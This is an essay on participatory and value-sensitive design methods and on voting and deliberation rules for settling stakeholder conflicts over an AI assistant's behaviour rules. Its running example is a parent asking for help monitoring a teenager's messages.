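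The paper distinguishes three ways people can differ about a value they all profess. Listing a value such as "fairness" in a behavior document settles none of these differences. People may interpret the value differently, as when a statement blaming immigrants for every problem is hate speech to some and a political opinion to others. They may rank it differently against another value, such as freedom of speech. And the same interpretation may call for different actions in different settings. Suppose fairness means doing the best for whoever is worst off. In lending, this could mean taking special care not to approve loans that people cannot repay, because the debt may harm them for years. In medicine, it could mean taking special care not to miss an illness, even if that means some false alarms.

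Arzberger and colleagues write that a situated understanding of values still rests on a normative basis, and they do not conclude that all local views are equally good. Their example of such a basis is act utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one that produces the most happiness. Other people would choose a different basis, but if one is needed, better interviews alone cannot justify a choice of values.

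### The objection that value-sensitive design needs an ethical theory

Manders-Huits (2011), in *What Values in Design?*, warned that value-sensitive design risks committing the naturalistic fallacy by inferring what a design ought to respect from what people value. She argued that designers need an explicit and justified ethical starting point, partly because they otherwise have no principled way to trade one value against another. Jacobs and Huldtgren (2018), in *Why Value Sensitive Design Needs Ethical Commitments*, added that designers without an ethical theory cannot tell moral values from mere preferences, and may end up with an unlimited set of values with no principle behind it.

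In the parent's case, an interviewer might learn that the parent claims a right to know everything that happens under their roof, that the teenager would be humiliated if anyone read about their crush, and that a friend has disclosed a suicide attempt in confidence. All of these matter to people, but someone still has to decide whether the parent's claim is a moral one or only a wish for control, and whether to keep the friend's confidence if the friend is in danger. More interviews would not settle these questions even if everyone gave the same answers, because a whole community can agree on a practice that harms its children.

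Defenders can reply that the approach was never meant to draw moral conclusions from surveys alone. Its definition of a value already stresses ethics and morality, and its conceptual investigations are supposed to analyze values philosophically. This answers a crude version of the objection, in which designers simply build whatever people say they want, but it does not answer Jacobs and Huldtgren, because designers who are told to focus on morality still need a way to recognize a moral value.

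A better reply is that an ethical theory would create a similar problem. If the developer said its rules followed utilitarianism, a parent who rejected utilitarianism would have no more reason to accept them than if the developer had relied on its own taste. Moral philosophers have not agreed on a theory, and a design team is unlikely to agree on one in the time it has. The people affected could also reasonably ask to take part in choosing the theory.

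This is a good argument against basing a design on one complete moral theory, but Jacobs and Huldtgren favor a mid-level theory instead, with principles that are specific enough to guide a decision and that people can accept for different ultimate reasons. Principles of medical ethics, such as respecting a patient's autonomy and avoiding harm, are at roughly this level. For the parent's request, the group might adopt the principle that an adult may intrude on a teenager's privacy only as far as a serious danger requires. A religious parent and a secular youth worker could both accept this. The principle would also rule out "I pay for the phone" as a sufficient reason, however many parents gave it.

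The group could defend such a principle by discussing it, an idea Borning and colleagues took from Habermas. A value has a better claim to bind people if they still accept it after hearing objections from those it affects. But the organizers must already believe that the teenager's interests count as well as the parent's, and that nobody should threaten anyone else into agreeing. They cannot get these beliefs from the discussion, since they need them to decide what a fair discussion is. So the critics are right that value-sensitive design needs some ethical commitments, but these can be much more modest than a complete theory of what people ought to do.

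Friedman and colleagues offer the motto "progress, not perfection", and compare values with reliability and efficiency, which designers pursue without fully achieving. That is sensible advice for a team wondering whether to begin. But the group writing the family rule disagrees about what would count as progress, whereas a reliability engineer usually knows which of two bridges is more likely to stand.

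### STELA and moral graph elicitation

In 2024, two groups of researchers published methods for eliciting values for language models from the public. Both groups tried to do more than ask people which of two answers they preferred, though neither method was a form of value-sensitive design.

In *STELA*, Bergman and colleagues (2024) held a series of deliberative discussions with four historically underrepresented groups in the United States to identify norms for how a language model should behave. The participants discussed text that models had written, which is easier than discussing fairness in general because people can point to the sentence that bothers them and explain what is wrong with it. Bergman and colleagues concluded that such discussions bring out norms that people hold but have not put into words, and give AI developers context they would otherwise lack.

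STELA is a good response to Le Dantec and colleagues, since its norms came from what the groups said about specific answers. It is a weaker answer to the objection about justification. One moral argument for listening first to groups that developers have usually ignored is that they may know about harms that others have not experienced. That argument supports including these groups, but it does not show that every norm they state is correct. The results also cannot show how common a view is within a group, since discussions like these explore reasons and are not surveys.

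Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) approached justification more directly in *What Are Human Values, and How Do We Align AI to Them?*. They tested moral graph elicitation with a representative sample of 500 Americans and three deliberately divisive questions, one of which concerned advice about an abortion. A language model interviewed each participant about what should guide the answer. The aim was to find the considerations behind a slogan or a political position, such as helping the person seeking advice notice what she thinks is important. The participants then compared pairs of values, and their judgments formed a graph in which an arrow runs from one value to another that people considered wiser in the same context.

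Of the participants, 89.1 percent felt that the process represented them well, and 89 percent thought the final graph was fair, even if others had not judged their value the wisest. The researchers reported that values drawn from relevant experience often ranked at the top. In the abortion case, these included values from women who had sought advice about abortion themselves, although nobody had told the system in advance to treat them as experts.

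Asking which value is wiser is an improvement on asking what people want. Someone can prefer strict obedience from a child and still admit that another parent's patience is wiser, which a survey of preferences would miss. The philosopher Charles Taylor, whose work inspired the method, made a similar distinction between having a desire and judging it worth having. Because the method compares values in a particular situation, it also avoids a single ranking for every case.

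Still, a graph of what 500 people consider wiser records their judgments. Manders-Huits's objection applies to it, because most people in a sample can be wrong about what is wise, particularly if they share a prejudice. The 89 percent who called the graph fair give the result some democratic support, which matters for a rule that will apply to them. Their approval does not show that the values are right or that people outside the United States would accept them. One could answer that moral knowledge has no better source than people's considered judgments, corrected by the experience of others. That is a respectable position in ethics, but the researchers have to argue for it, because the data cannot establish it. The method also needs a rule for combining the participants' judgments, just as preference learning does.

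In 2025, some of the same researchers and others broadened the argument. *Full-Stack Alignment*, by Edelman and colleagues, proposed "thick models of value", structured descriptions that would let a system distinguish lasting values from passing preferences and apply those values in new situations. This addresses Jacobs and Huldtgren's complaint that designers confuse the two. But a person may hold a bad value for a lifetime, so the persistence of a value does not by itself justify building it into a machine.

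In *How Designers Envision Value-Oriented AI Design Concepts with Generative AI* (Sinlapanuntakul, Dangol and colleagues, 2026), 18 professional designers had 20 minutes to sketch a future AI product using a generative AI tool. Each picked one value and tried to keep to it throughout. They were better at recognizing possible harms than at explaining what it would mean to fulfil their chosen value. They also worried that the tool's assumptions could pass into the product. Moral graph elicitation carries a similar risk, because a language model conducts the interviews and may steer people toward its usual way of putting things.

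The study was a short exercise with individual designers, and the researchers did not present it as a test of value-sensitive design, which they call contested and unevenly adopted. But its finding about harms suggests how a group might begin. The people discussing the parent's request would probably agree quickly that the assistant must not help an abuser get into a child's phone, and take much longer to agree on how much privacy a 15-year-old deserves. If they considered only the harms of reading the messages, the safest rule would be to refuse every such request, even from a parent whose child was in danger.

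## Discovering requirements by building mock-ups with users

The group writing the family rule could agree on a sound principle for the parent's request and still dislike the replies it led to, because they had not seen any replies when they agreed. Participatory designers faced a similar difficulty in UTOPIA, the newspaper project that overlooked the typists. They had people do their ordinary work on mock-ups of the equipment and worked out the requirements from what happened.

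### The UTOPIA project

During the 1970s, Nordic unions mostly tried to limit the harm from computer systems employers were introducing. According to UTOPIA's 1980 research program, this was not enough because existing machines often ruled out the kind of work the unions wanted. A project to design an alternative began in 1981 on the initiative of the Nordic Graphical Union, whose members could lose their occupations to computers. Lundin recounts in *Designing Democracy* (2011) that organized labor in Britain and the United States generally resisted the new technology, while the Nordic unions hoped to keep their members' jobs by shaping it.

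About fifteen people took part, including five union members, four in Stockholm and one in Aarhus, who worked with computer scientists and social researchers. Swedish public bodies provided most of the money. The team cooperated with Liber, a state-owned publisher and computer supplier that was developing a newspaper system called TIPS. Lundin thinks the project would probably not have happened without this network of government agencies.

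The work concerned image processing and page make-up, the job of fitting text, headlines and pictures onto a newspaper page. Typographers had once made up pages in lead, and later by cutting out text with a knife and pasting it onto a sheet. The researchers started by interviewing them and used their answers to diagram existing and future systems. Pelle Ehn, who led the project, calls this approach "not very successful" in *Setting the Stage for Design as Action* (1992). The work went better once the researchers and typographers visited workplaces, trade shows and vendors together and spent far more time teaching each other their trades. They also began to model the new tools on the typographers' traditional ones and to build mock-ups.

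In *Co-operative Design*, Bødker, Ehn and colleagues describe building wooden mice, a cardboard laser printer and paper menus. They simulated each step of a task with sequences of color slides and pasted the pictures on the walls. The group used a box of waxed cards to try out different ways of organizing the work, and they had a real graphic workstation for showing prototypes.

A typographer could sit down at a mock-up of a workstation and lay out a page. In *Scandinavian Design*, Ehn describes one who said the screen should be big enough to show a full spread, and who demonstrated how he cropped a picture as he explained it. The designers could in turn build technical limits into the mock-up. For example, they knew that high-resolution screens larger than 22 inches were very expensive.

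The cardboard printer was an empty box with "desktop laser printer" written on top. The typographers had never heard of such printers, which in 1982 existed only in advanced research laboratories. But the box reminded them of the proof machine they had used in the days of lead type, so they could picture what a modern version would do for them.

The mock-ups led to a requirement specification, which the team wrote for the system that the Swedish supplier was developing. In 1983 the team also published specifications of what workers should demand when an employer introduced new technology or reorganized work, and unions used these in collective bargaining and local negotiations. Ehn objects to specifications that designers write from interviews and then treat as a complete picture of the job.

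### The pilot at *Aftonbladet*

The Stockholm newspaper *Aftonbladet*, which had ties to the Social Democrats, agreed to a pilot installation. Kraft and Bansler (1992), in *The Collective Resource Approach*, report that under an agreement with Liber, project members were to help install the system, define how people would work with it and recommend training. Management refused to cooperate or adopt the new work organization, and the journalists' union also opposed the experiment. *Aftonbladet* bought the technology, but the project had to give up its plans for how people would work with it. Kraft and Bansler are critics of the union projects, but the project's own members also value the pilot less than the methods and experience they gained. The supplier later ran short of capital and sold the rights to a company interested mainly in image processing.

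Ehn suggests that a lack of cooperation between unions may have defeated the project's hopes more than the owners, the vendors or the technology did. New machines had unsettled who did which job at a newspaper. In 1985 the project's magazine printed a picture, reproduced in Liverpool Biennial's *Utopia and the Metainterface*, of graphic designers, journalists and researchers in a "battle over the midfield". The five union members all came from the graphic workers' side of that battle. Their sessions could reveal what they needed to make good pages, but not whether journalists would accept the arrangement. Having journalists at the mock-up might have brought the conflict out earlier, but it would not have given anyone the power to overrule management, which is central to the wider dispute over what the union projects achieved.

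The outcome also shows that a buyer can adopt part of a specification and ignore the rest. Screen size is built into the machine, so an employer gets it with the purchase, but the employer can still ignore a requirement about who does which job. Similarly, patients and staff might together design AI software to transcribe consultations, on the understanding that a nurse checks every summary. The hospital could then install the software without assigning any nurses to check.

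### Practical knowledge and language games

Ehn explains the failure of the interviews with the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's idea that words get their meaning from the activities in which people use them. Wittgenstein called these activities language games. People learn the rules of such a game by taking part, and many of the rules are never written down. Someone who has mastered them can apply them to new cases and recognize a mistake, often without being able to state the rule it breaks.

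Wittgenstein compared three things a person might know: the height of Mont Blanc, how people use the word "game", and how a clarinet sounds. Anyone who knows the height can say it. Most people use the word "game" correctly but struggle to define it, and no description conveys how a clarinet sounds. Ehn found all three kinds of knowledge among the typographers. They could name their tools and describe the order in which they placed text and headlines on a page. They could explain what counted as a good layout only by pointing to good and bad examples, and they could not put into words how they handled the knife.

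Interviews gave the designers only the knowledge that typographers could put into words. When the typographers worked with a mock-up, they could also use what they couldn't put into words, because the situation was similar enough to their daily work. On this account, a mock-up doesn't have to look much like the finished product. The empty box worked because it reminded the typographers of the proof machine. The participants also don't all have to understand the exercise in the same way. Wittgenstein remarked that children who had never heard of trains could still learn a game of trains from other children, and Ehn thinks designers and users can likewise work together with a mock-up that means different things to each of them.

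This account of why interviews miss things is persuasive, but the evidence that the mock-ups helped is weaker. That evidence comes from the people who ran the project, and they changed several things at once, so the joint visits and the extra time may have produced much of the benefit. An interviewer who had brought newspaper pages and asked what was wrong with each might also have learned a lot about layout.

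Ehn also admits that a method that relies on existing skill may hinder radically new designs, which might call for different skills and different users. Typographers at a mock-up can work out how they would like to lay out pages, but they are less likely to ask whether newspapers will need typographers. He adds that most users found design work boring, and some dropped out as a result. He quotes the management theorist Russell Ackoff, who held that participation succeeds only if it makes a difference to the participants, is likely to lead to results, and is fun.

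A mock-up is also less direct than it seems. *News from Nowhere*, a history of participatory design in Scandinavian workplaces, notes the paradox that designers invited people in to do away with indirect representation, yet produced many mock-ups, maps and questionnaires. All of these reflect their makers' choices. The typographers could judge a desktop printer only because the researchers knew about such machines and put a box on the table to represent one.

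### What questionnaires leave out

If Ehn is right, a specification that developers draw up from questionnaires will contain only what respondents can put into words about situations the questionnaire's author thought of. This matters for an AI assistant because many of the qualities people want in its replies, like the qualities of a good layout, are hard to put into words. Suppose a developer asks ten thousand people whether an assistant should be tactful with a worried parent. Nearly all will say yes. If the developer then shows them five replies to one such parent, they may disagree about which is tactful, and few will be able to give a definition that settles the matter.

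Adding sample replies to the questionnaire, like those in the STELA discussions, would help. But survey respondents don't need anything from the replies they read. A parent trying to find out what is wrong with a child may notice that they still don't know what to do next after reading a kind and balanced answer.

Developers still need surveys, like the OneBusAway team's survey of bus drivers, to find out how common a view is. It would make sense to have a small group act out the situation first, and then ask a large sample about the problems the group ran into. Surveying first risks measuring opinions precisely on questions that turn out not to matter.

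### Mock-ups of AI systems

A typographer looking at a cardboard mock-up of a printer knew that it would print the page he had just made. With a language model, people need to judge the output itself, and a paper mock-up of a chat can show only a few replies that somebody wrote beforehand, out of the endless range the model might give. The participants' objections are also harder to use. An objection that a screen is too small for a full spread applies to every spread, but if a teenager says that one reply sounds like a police officer, someone still has to work out what this implies for all the other replies.

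Unlike the UTOPIA team in 1982, developers can now easily try out a working language model. They could put a draft of the family rule into a model's instructions, give participants messages from a fictional 15-year-old, and ask them to look for problems. A parent who told an interviewer that the friends' privacy matters might, within a minute, ask the assistant who "Jonas" is and where he lives. The group would then see that it needs a rule about identifying friends, and it could write one, change the instructions and run the scene again the same afternoon.

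Such a session is much closer to the typographer's work at the workstation than a paper chat would be. It still covers only the situations that people think to act out, and the model may answer the same question differently the next day. A parent in a workshop is also calmer than one who has just found a frightening message. Some problems will appear only when people use the model after release.

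The larger doubt is about skill, because the typographers had practiced their trade for years, whereas most parents have never asked a machine to interpret their child's messages. In *A Visit to the 'New Utopia'*, Iversen, Kanstrup and Petersen (2004) observe that the Scandinavian method developed with a fairly uniform group of specialized workers. Outside the workplace, unions cannot organize participation, people have to give up their spare time to take part, and very different groups use the same mass-produced product. They write that the idea of the computer as a skilled worker's tool "seems to break down" when privacy, emotions and lifestyle affect how people use it. They want to keep the project's ideals of democracy, emancipation and quality, but say that designers must reinterpret them.

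Experience with children suggests that participants need some relevant practice, though it need not come from a trade. Bødker and colleagues describe KidStory, a project that began in 1998, in which schoolchildren in Sweden and England helped to design computer tools for telling stories together. One team of four children and two adults built a mock-up of a storytelling machine, and a die from a mock-up became a working recorder of sound and images. The children knew about telling stories, but they were used to doing what adults told them, and the adults were used to being in charge. Learning to work as partners took time and patience. Teenagers in the family group would be in a similar position, because they know how a group chat works far better than the adults do but might be slow to correct them. Youth workers and crisis-line staff have the most practice in answering frightened parents.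 The method should transfer best to requests where at least one participant has this kind of experience.

*Three Lessons from Citizen-Centric Participatory AI Design* (Schneiders, Kiden and colleagues, 2026) reports three workshops that applied mock-ups to AI agents, systems that carry out tasks for people. The workshops had 8, 6 and 43 participants. The abstract dates them all to 2025, but the text dates them to 2024 and 2025. The two small workshops brought in members of the public, including students, priests, journalists and retirees. After a short introduction to AI, the participants completed stories that began with someone waking up to find that an agent had done something extraordinary or awful. They then built models of agents from materials such as Lego, Play-Doh and magazine cuttings, and described how each agent might help or harm the community it was meant for.

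This produced 14 models, each with its own uses and stories. In the third workshop, different participants, including government officials, AI experts, and staff from industry and NGOs, reviewed the models in five groups. They placed each agent on a timeline from 2025 to 2035, judged whether it could work, and suggested improvements and the resources it would need.

Schneiders and colleagues present their findings as three difficulties. Because every workshop had new participants, the people who built the models never heard what the experts thought of them. Members of the public and the researchers also lacked a common vocabulary, including a shared understanding of the word "agent". The introduction was meant to supply one, but the researchers came from a computer science department and admit that it may have nudged participants toward the researchers' views. The third and hardest difficulty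 was turning the models into something a developer could build. The third workshop gave the researchers first impressions of what was feasible, and they propose following up each idea with targeted studies and working prototypes. They report no requirement that a developer has adopted.

The difference from UTOPIA may explain some of this. The typographers did their own job at the mock-up, so each complaint concerned a particular step, such as fitting a spread onto the screen. The workshop participants imagined an agent and told stories about it, which is closer to the unfinished robot-nanny story that Liao and Muller used. Such stories can reveal hopes and fears that the researchers had not considered. But a Play-Doh agent can't act, so the participants never saw it misread an instruction or book the wrong train, and had no occasion to interrupt it and say what it should have done.

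They also had no equivalent of the proof machine. The nearest familiar thing to an AI agent is probably a human assistant, but that comparison could mislead people into assuming that the agent will be discreet or will know when to stop and ask. A working prototype with a dummy email account and play money would let them test those assumptions. A retiree could ask it to arrange a visit to her sister, watch it work, and stop it when she would want a human assistant to check with her. It would take several sessions, preferably with the same people, to learn whether they stop it at the same point once they are used to it.

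## Settling conflicts between stakeholders

Members of the family group may still disagree after trying out replies on a working model. Suppose they are considering four rules for when a parent asks for help reading a 15-year-old's messages. The assistant could refuse in every case, help if the teenager knows, help secretly, or decline to help with monitoring but offer alternatives, such as advice on starting a conversation.

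Practitioners of value-sensitive design call such conflicts value tensions. Friedman, Harbers and colleagues (2021), in *Eight grand challenges for value sensitive design from the 2016 Lorentz workshop*, note that these can occur within one person, between people, or within a single value, as when respecting one person's autonomy limits another's. A parent who wants both to know what is wrong and to be trusted has a tension of the first kind. According to the paper, some tensions, such as certain conflicts between liberty and equality, have no solution. The assistant still needs a rule for handling them.

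### Value dams and flows

Value-sensitive design has its own procedure for such choices, called value dams and flows. Designers ask stakeholders what they think of each option, then discard every option that even a small percentage strongly oppose (the dams). Of the remaining options, they favor those that many people like (the flows).

The order is meant to give a strong objection more weight than a mild preference. If 30 people would slightly enjoy a feature and three would be frightened by it, a majority vote would approve it, but the dam might stop it. Deciding how many objections make a dam is difficult. Friedman and colleagues report in their survey of methods that researchers have used a threshold of roughly 7 to 10 percent, and they call the right figure an open research question.

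In an early use of the method, published in 2007, Miller and colleagues applied it to a code and knowledge repository at a large software organization, where privacy and anonymity had to be balanced against reputation. They used the method to choose the software's features and the company's policy on its use. The phone-monitoring study, another early use, applied the method to identify conditions under which an application should not collect certain data about teenagers and pass it to their parents.

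*Patients, Pacemakers, and Implantable Defibrillators* (Denning, Borning and colleagues, 2010) describes more fully how the method works with real answers. Some heart implants communicate by radio so that doctors can adjust them without touching the patient. In 2008 researchers, including some who worked on this study, had shown that an outsider with cheap home-made equipment could change the settings of one model or make it deliver a large shock. Strong protection, however, might also lock out emergency room staff. Denning and colleagues therefore used mock-ups to ask patients at a Boston clinic about eight possible security systems. They reported on 13 patients and could use the ratings of 11.

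| Security system | Liked | Disliked |
|---|---|---|
| Bracelet engraved with a password | 0% | 27% |
| Password tattooed as a visible barcode | 9% | 55% |
| Barcode tattoo visible only under ultraviolet light | 18% | 27% |
| Wristband that blocks strangers while worn | 0% | 36% |
| The same wristband, which also warns of magnets and calls for help | 45% | 27% |
| The same wristband, with an extra function the patient chooses | 0% | 36% |
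| Implant that opens access when it detects an emergency | 27% | 18% |
| Device that staff hold against the patient's body to gain access | 27% | 0% |

Denning and colleagues state no numerical threshold. Any threshold in the usual range of 7 to 10 percent would have removed every system except the device that staff hold against the body. Nobody disliked that device, but only three of the 11 patients liked it.

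The researchers then looked instead for a set of systems that together would give each patient at least one acceptable choice. They kept the device that nobody disliked and added the wristband that calls for help. The implant that detects emergencies was less disliked than the wristband, but it mostly appealed to the same patients as the first device. With these two systems, seven of the 11 patients had one they liked. Adding the ultraviolet tattoo raised this to nine, and the other two patients liked none of the eight systems.

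The original dam would have excluded both the tattoo and the wristband, since three of the 11 patients disliked each. The revised method allowed both because a patient who hated tattoos could choose something else. This was a reasonable change for a device in the patient's own body, but emergency staff would lose time working out which system a patient had, and hospitals would need equipment and training for every system.

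The same solution would not work for the parent's request. If the developer offered secret monitoring as one of several settings, the parent would make a choice that the teenager had to live with. Offering options reduces conflict when each person can choose for themselves, but this conflict is over what one person may do to another.

The study also shows that a percentage can obscure important differences between objections. One patient disliked the visible tattoo because she was Jewish and associated a tattoo on the arm with concentration camps. Another thought it looked too busy. A tally of dislikes gives the two objections equal weight, although most people would think the first is a much better reason to abandon the idea. The study's design advice does draw on such reasons, and includes avoiding unwanted historical associations.

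### The family rule under different thresholds

To see the effect of the threshold, suppose 20 parents and 20 teenagers say which of the four options for the family rule they approve of and which they strongly object to.

| Option | Strong objections | Approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Always refuse | 3 | 9 |
| Help if the teenager knows | 2 | 28 (20 parents, 8 teenagers) |
| Help secretly | 17 | 12 |
| Offer alternatives to monitoring | 1 | 27 (12 parents, 15 teenagers) |

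Assume the dam removes any option whose share of objectors reaches the threshold. With a threshold of 10 percent, four objections are enough, so the dam removes only secret help. Of the three remaining options, "help if the teenager knows" wins by 28 approvals to 27.

With a threshold of 5 percent, two objections are enough to remove an option. That also removes refusal and "help if the teenager knows", leaving only the alternatives. Nobody has changed their mind, but a parent who asks the assistant to explain a group chat will now get advice on talking to the child instead.

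The stricter threshold also gives individuals a great deal of power. If one of the two people who objected to "help if the teenager knows" had called it merely unpleasant, that option would have survived and won. The result also depends on who happens to be selected for the panel. If exactly 5 percent of everyone concerned would strongly object to an option, a 5 percent dam would remove it in about six out of ten random panels of 40 people.

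The organizers must also choose whether the percentage refers to the whole panel or to each group. All 20 parents approve of "help if the teenager knows", so both objectors must be teenagers. They make up 5 percent of the panel but 10 percent of the teenagers, so applying the 10 percent dam to each group separately would remove this option. It would also remove refusal, because at least two of its three objectors must belong to the same group. Only the alternatives would remain, which is the opposite of the earlier result, when the same threshold applied to the whole panel.

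The make-up of the panel can matter even more. Suppose all 17 people who strongly objected to secret help were teenagers. A panel of 38 parents and two teenagers would then include at most two strong objectors, so a 10 percent dam would not block secret help. The teenager's friends are not on the panel.

Herrmann, Schmid and colleagues criticize the method in *Design Requirements for Value-Critical Systems* for aggregating responses without accounting for unequal power or ethically relevant differences between groups. In the example, a teenager whose privacy is at stake counts the same as a parent who would find a refusal inconvenient. Separate dams for each group would answer part of this criticism, since a large group could no longer outnumber a small one. But someone would still have to decide which groups get their own dams, and whether teenagers with violent parents are one of them.

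Defenders of the method can point out that it is meant to narrow a set of designs, and that designers are supposed to use it alongside interviews and conceptual analysis. If the two teenagers who objected explain that they fear violence at home, the team can act on that, whatever the percentage. This is a good defense of using dams as a warning but a weaker one of letting the count decide, because the team would be acting on the teenagers' reason, which it could have done without a threshold.

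### Negotiation in WinWin

Requirements engineers have usually settled conflicts by bargaining. The best-known method, WinWin, grew out of a theory of project management that the software engineer Barry Boehm published with Rony Ross in 1989. They argued that a software project succeeds only if it makes winners of everyone whose cooperation it needs. A customer who gets every feature at a price that ruins the supplier soon loses too, because nobody will be left to maintain the software.

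In WinWin, the parties first write down their win conditions, the things each must get from the project to count it a success. They then compare the conditions and record every conflict as an issue. Anyone may propose options for resolving an issue. When all the parties accept an option, they record an agreement, which covers the win conditions involved. The negotiation is complete when agreements cover all the win conditions and no issue is still open. In the 1990s Boehm's group at the University of Southern California used the method with student teams developing multimedia applications for the university's library.

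In the family case, a parent might write, "I find out quickly if my child is in danger." A teenager might write, "Nobody reads my messages behind my back." The developer might add that its assistant must not help a stalker who claims to be a parent. The first two conditions conflict only if secretly reading the messages is the only way to discover the danger. Someone could propose that the assistant explain slang in messages the parent already has, describe warning signs, and help plan a conversation, but never help anyone get past a phone's lock. If everyone accepts this proposal, no threshold or vote is necessary.

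Bargaining can thus produce an option that was not on the original list, which counting ratings cannot do. Friedman and colleagues suggest in the 2021 paper that stakeholders may sometimes negotiate a solution themselves, or that an innovative design may remove the tension. They leave open whether discussing values, rather than interests, makes such negotiations easier. In the family case, discussing values would probably help at first, because "I want my child to be safe" leaves more room for agreement than "I want to read the messages."

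The rule that everyone must agree is also a value choice. It protects each party from being outvoted, but it favors whoever loses least if there is no agreement. A library and the team building its software both lose if their talks fail, so both have reason to compromise. If the family talks fail, the developer can release the assistant with whatever rule it already had, and a teenager has nothing to withhold. Boehm's theory also concerns stakeholders critical to a project's success, so it could leave out the teenager's friends, as ranking stakeholders by power does.

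Bargaining also works by exchange. A customer may accept a later delivery in return for a lower price, and both customer and supplier can be satisfied. It is harder to say what a teenager could properly receive in return for letting a parent read a friend's account of a suicide attempt, because the secret belongs partly to the friend and the teenager isn't entitled to trade it.

### WeBuildAI and votes by models

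Negotiation takes time, and some systems have to settle conflicts many times a day. In *WeBuildAI* (2019), Min Kyung Lee and colleagues described a way to automate such decisions. They worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh nonprofit whose volunteers take surplus food from shops and other donors to organizations that serve people in need. Somebody had to decide which organization would receive each donation. A nearby recipient saves the volunteer a long drive, but a more distant one may serve a poorer neighborhood or have gone weeks without a delivery.

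The participants came from the groups with a stake in that decision: donors, volunteers, recipient organizations and the nonprofit's own staff. The researchers showed each participant pairs of possible recipients that differed in features such as distance, poverty in the area and the time since the last donation, and asked which should get the food. They then trained a model of each person's judgment on that person's answers. Participants could also write their own scoring rules, and then chose whichever represented them better, the trained model or their own rules.

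When a donation arrived, every participant's model ranked the possible recipients, and the system combined the rankings by Borda count. In a Borda count with four options, each voter gives three points to their first choice, two to the second, one to the third and none to the last. The option with the most points wins. The system used the result to recommend recipients to the staff member who assigned the deliveries.

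Lee and colleagues reported that participants felt confident the models represented their beliefs. They also found that the system distributed food more fairly than the nonprofit had in the past, favoring areas with more poverty and poorer access to food. Building the models also revealed inconsistencies in how the staff made decisions. The results are encouraging, but they come from one small organization whose members broadly agreed on its purpose. They disagreed about how to share out food, whereas some members of the family group think parental monitoring is wrong.

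The project was unusually open about one of its value choices, how much weight to give each group's votes. The participants themselves said what the weights should be, and on average they gave the most to the nonprofit's staff, who knew the whole operation. The researchers, however, chose the Borda count to combine the votes.

Both choices could decide the family rule. For simplicity, suppose that all parents rank the options in the order "help if the teenager knows", alternatives, secret help, refusal, and all teenagers rank them in the order alternatives, "help if the teenager knows", refusal, secret help. Each parent-teenager pair gives the two leading options five points each, so they tie if there are as many parents as teenagers. If the parents' votes get any extra weight, "help if the teenager knows" wins, and if the teenagers' votes do, the alternatives win.

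Whoever writes the list of options can also break the tie. Suppose the developer adds a fifth option, which lets the parent read first and tell the teenager within a week, and everyone ranks it just below "help if the teenager knows". A first place is now worth four points. "Help if the teenager knows" gets seven points from each pair and the alternatives get six, though nobody has changed their opinion of the original four options.

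A different voting rule would avoid this fault but have others. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, no method of combining people's rankings into a group ranking can meet a short list of conditions that each seem reasonable. One condition, which the Borda count breaks here, is that the group's ranking of two options should depend only on how people rank those two. Some voting rules may still be better than others, but choosing one involves deciding which fault matters least, and the people bound by the result have an interest in that decision.

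The Pittsburgh project kept the participants' models separate until the vote, which may be its most useful feature for developers of AI assistants. Developers usually pool annotators' comparisons in a single model, where a minority's judgments can disappear without anyone deciding to outvote them. A developer could instead train separate models on the judgments of parents and teenagers, see where they disagree about a reply, and publish the weights used to combine them. This would be harder than in Pittsburgh, because a few measurable features describe a food delivery fairly well, while the right reply to a worried parent may depend on a single phrase in the message.

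### The Polis score

Polis, an open-source website for public consultation, looks for opinions that opposing groups share. Taiwan used it in 2015 to consult the public on regulating Uber, and Anthropic later used it in its public-input experiment. Participants write short statements and vote to agree, disagree or pass on each other's statements. They can't reply to each other, which prevents quarrels but also direct answers to objections.

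The software sorts participants into a few groups according to how they have voted. For each statement it then calculates a smoothed rate of agreement in every group and multiplies the rates together. If *A* is the number of people in a group who agreed and *V* is the number who voted, the score is

score = (*A*₁ + 1)/(*V*₁ + 2) × (*A*₂ + 1)/(*V*₂ + 2) × …

with one fraction for each group. The added 1 and 2 keep a handful of votes from producing an extreme result. If only one person in a group has voted, and agreed, the rate is 2/3 instead of 100 percent. If nobody has voted, it is 1/2.

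The multiplication means that strong support in one group cannot fully make up for weak support in another. In the family example, assume that the software's groups happen to be the parents and the teenagers, and treat each approval as an agreement:

Help if the teenager knows: 21/22 × 9/22 ≈ 0.39

Offer alternatives: 13/22 × 16/22 ≈ 0.43

The alternatives win, although one fewer person approves of them. Secret help and refusal could not have won however their approvals were divided, because they would reach at most 0.10 and 0.06 respectively.

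The formula gives every group the same influence regardless of its size. If the panel had 200 parents and 20 teenagers, the teenagers' rate of agreement would count as much as the parents'. This is useful when a majority might otherwise impose a rule on the people most affected by it, but it also lets a small group protect an unfair advantage by holding back a change that nearly everyone else supports. The designers of Polis chose this balance, and a public body that uses the score adopts it, perhaps without discussing it.

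The software groups people by how they vote, so it may also miss a morally important difference. It would probably not put the two teenagers who strongly objected to "help if the teenager knows" in their own group. It would place them with other teenagers, most of whom have much less to fear, and count their objections only as two missing agreements in the score.

Statements that are easy to accept also tend to score high. If all 40 people agreed that parents should care about their children's safety, that statement would score 0.91, more than twice as much as any of the four options. It would fairly describe what the group has in common, but the assistant could not use it to decide what to do when a parent uploads a screenshot. Polis is therefore better at finding a starting point for agreement than at settling the question that remains.

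### Deliberation and aggregation

Dams, Borda counts and the Polis score all aggregate people's views as they stand, whereas deliberation may change them. WinWin lies between the two, since a party may accept an agreement because it was persuaded or because it got something in return.

The pacemaker patients were interviewed separately, so none could respond to another's reasons. A patient who merely found the visible tattoo too busy might have thought differently after hearing why it horrified someone else. In Pittsburgh, participants could reconsider their views while building their models, but a finished model keeps voting the same way until someone retrains it and does not change in response to other models.

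In the family group, an advocate could explain to the parents why the two teenagers object. A teenager may be unable to refuse when a violent parent announces that the assistant will help read the teenager's messages, so being told offers little protection. Some of the 20 parents who approved of that option might then change their minds, and others might propose an exception for conversations in which the parent sounds threatening. A new count would give a different and better result, because more of the people counted would know what they were approving.

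That is the main argument for deliberating before voting. Herrmann and colleagues similarly recommend that stakeholders compare alternative system behaviors in workshops or scenario-based discussions, and that designers document which values took priority and what compromises they made. The paper presents this as a requirement for future methods and does not test it.

Deliberation can also go wrong when a confident father talks more than three teenagers together, or when people say they agree because it is late and they want to go home. Friedman and colleagues point out in the 2021 paper that researchers decide which stakeholders to hear, in what order and how, and that value-sensitive design has not dealt with power directly. The family group would do well to discuss the options first and then vote by secret ballot, which at least lets a teenager disagree without having to face a parent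 afterwards.

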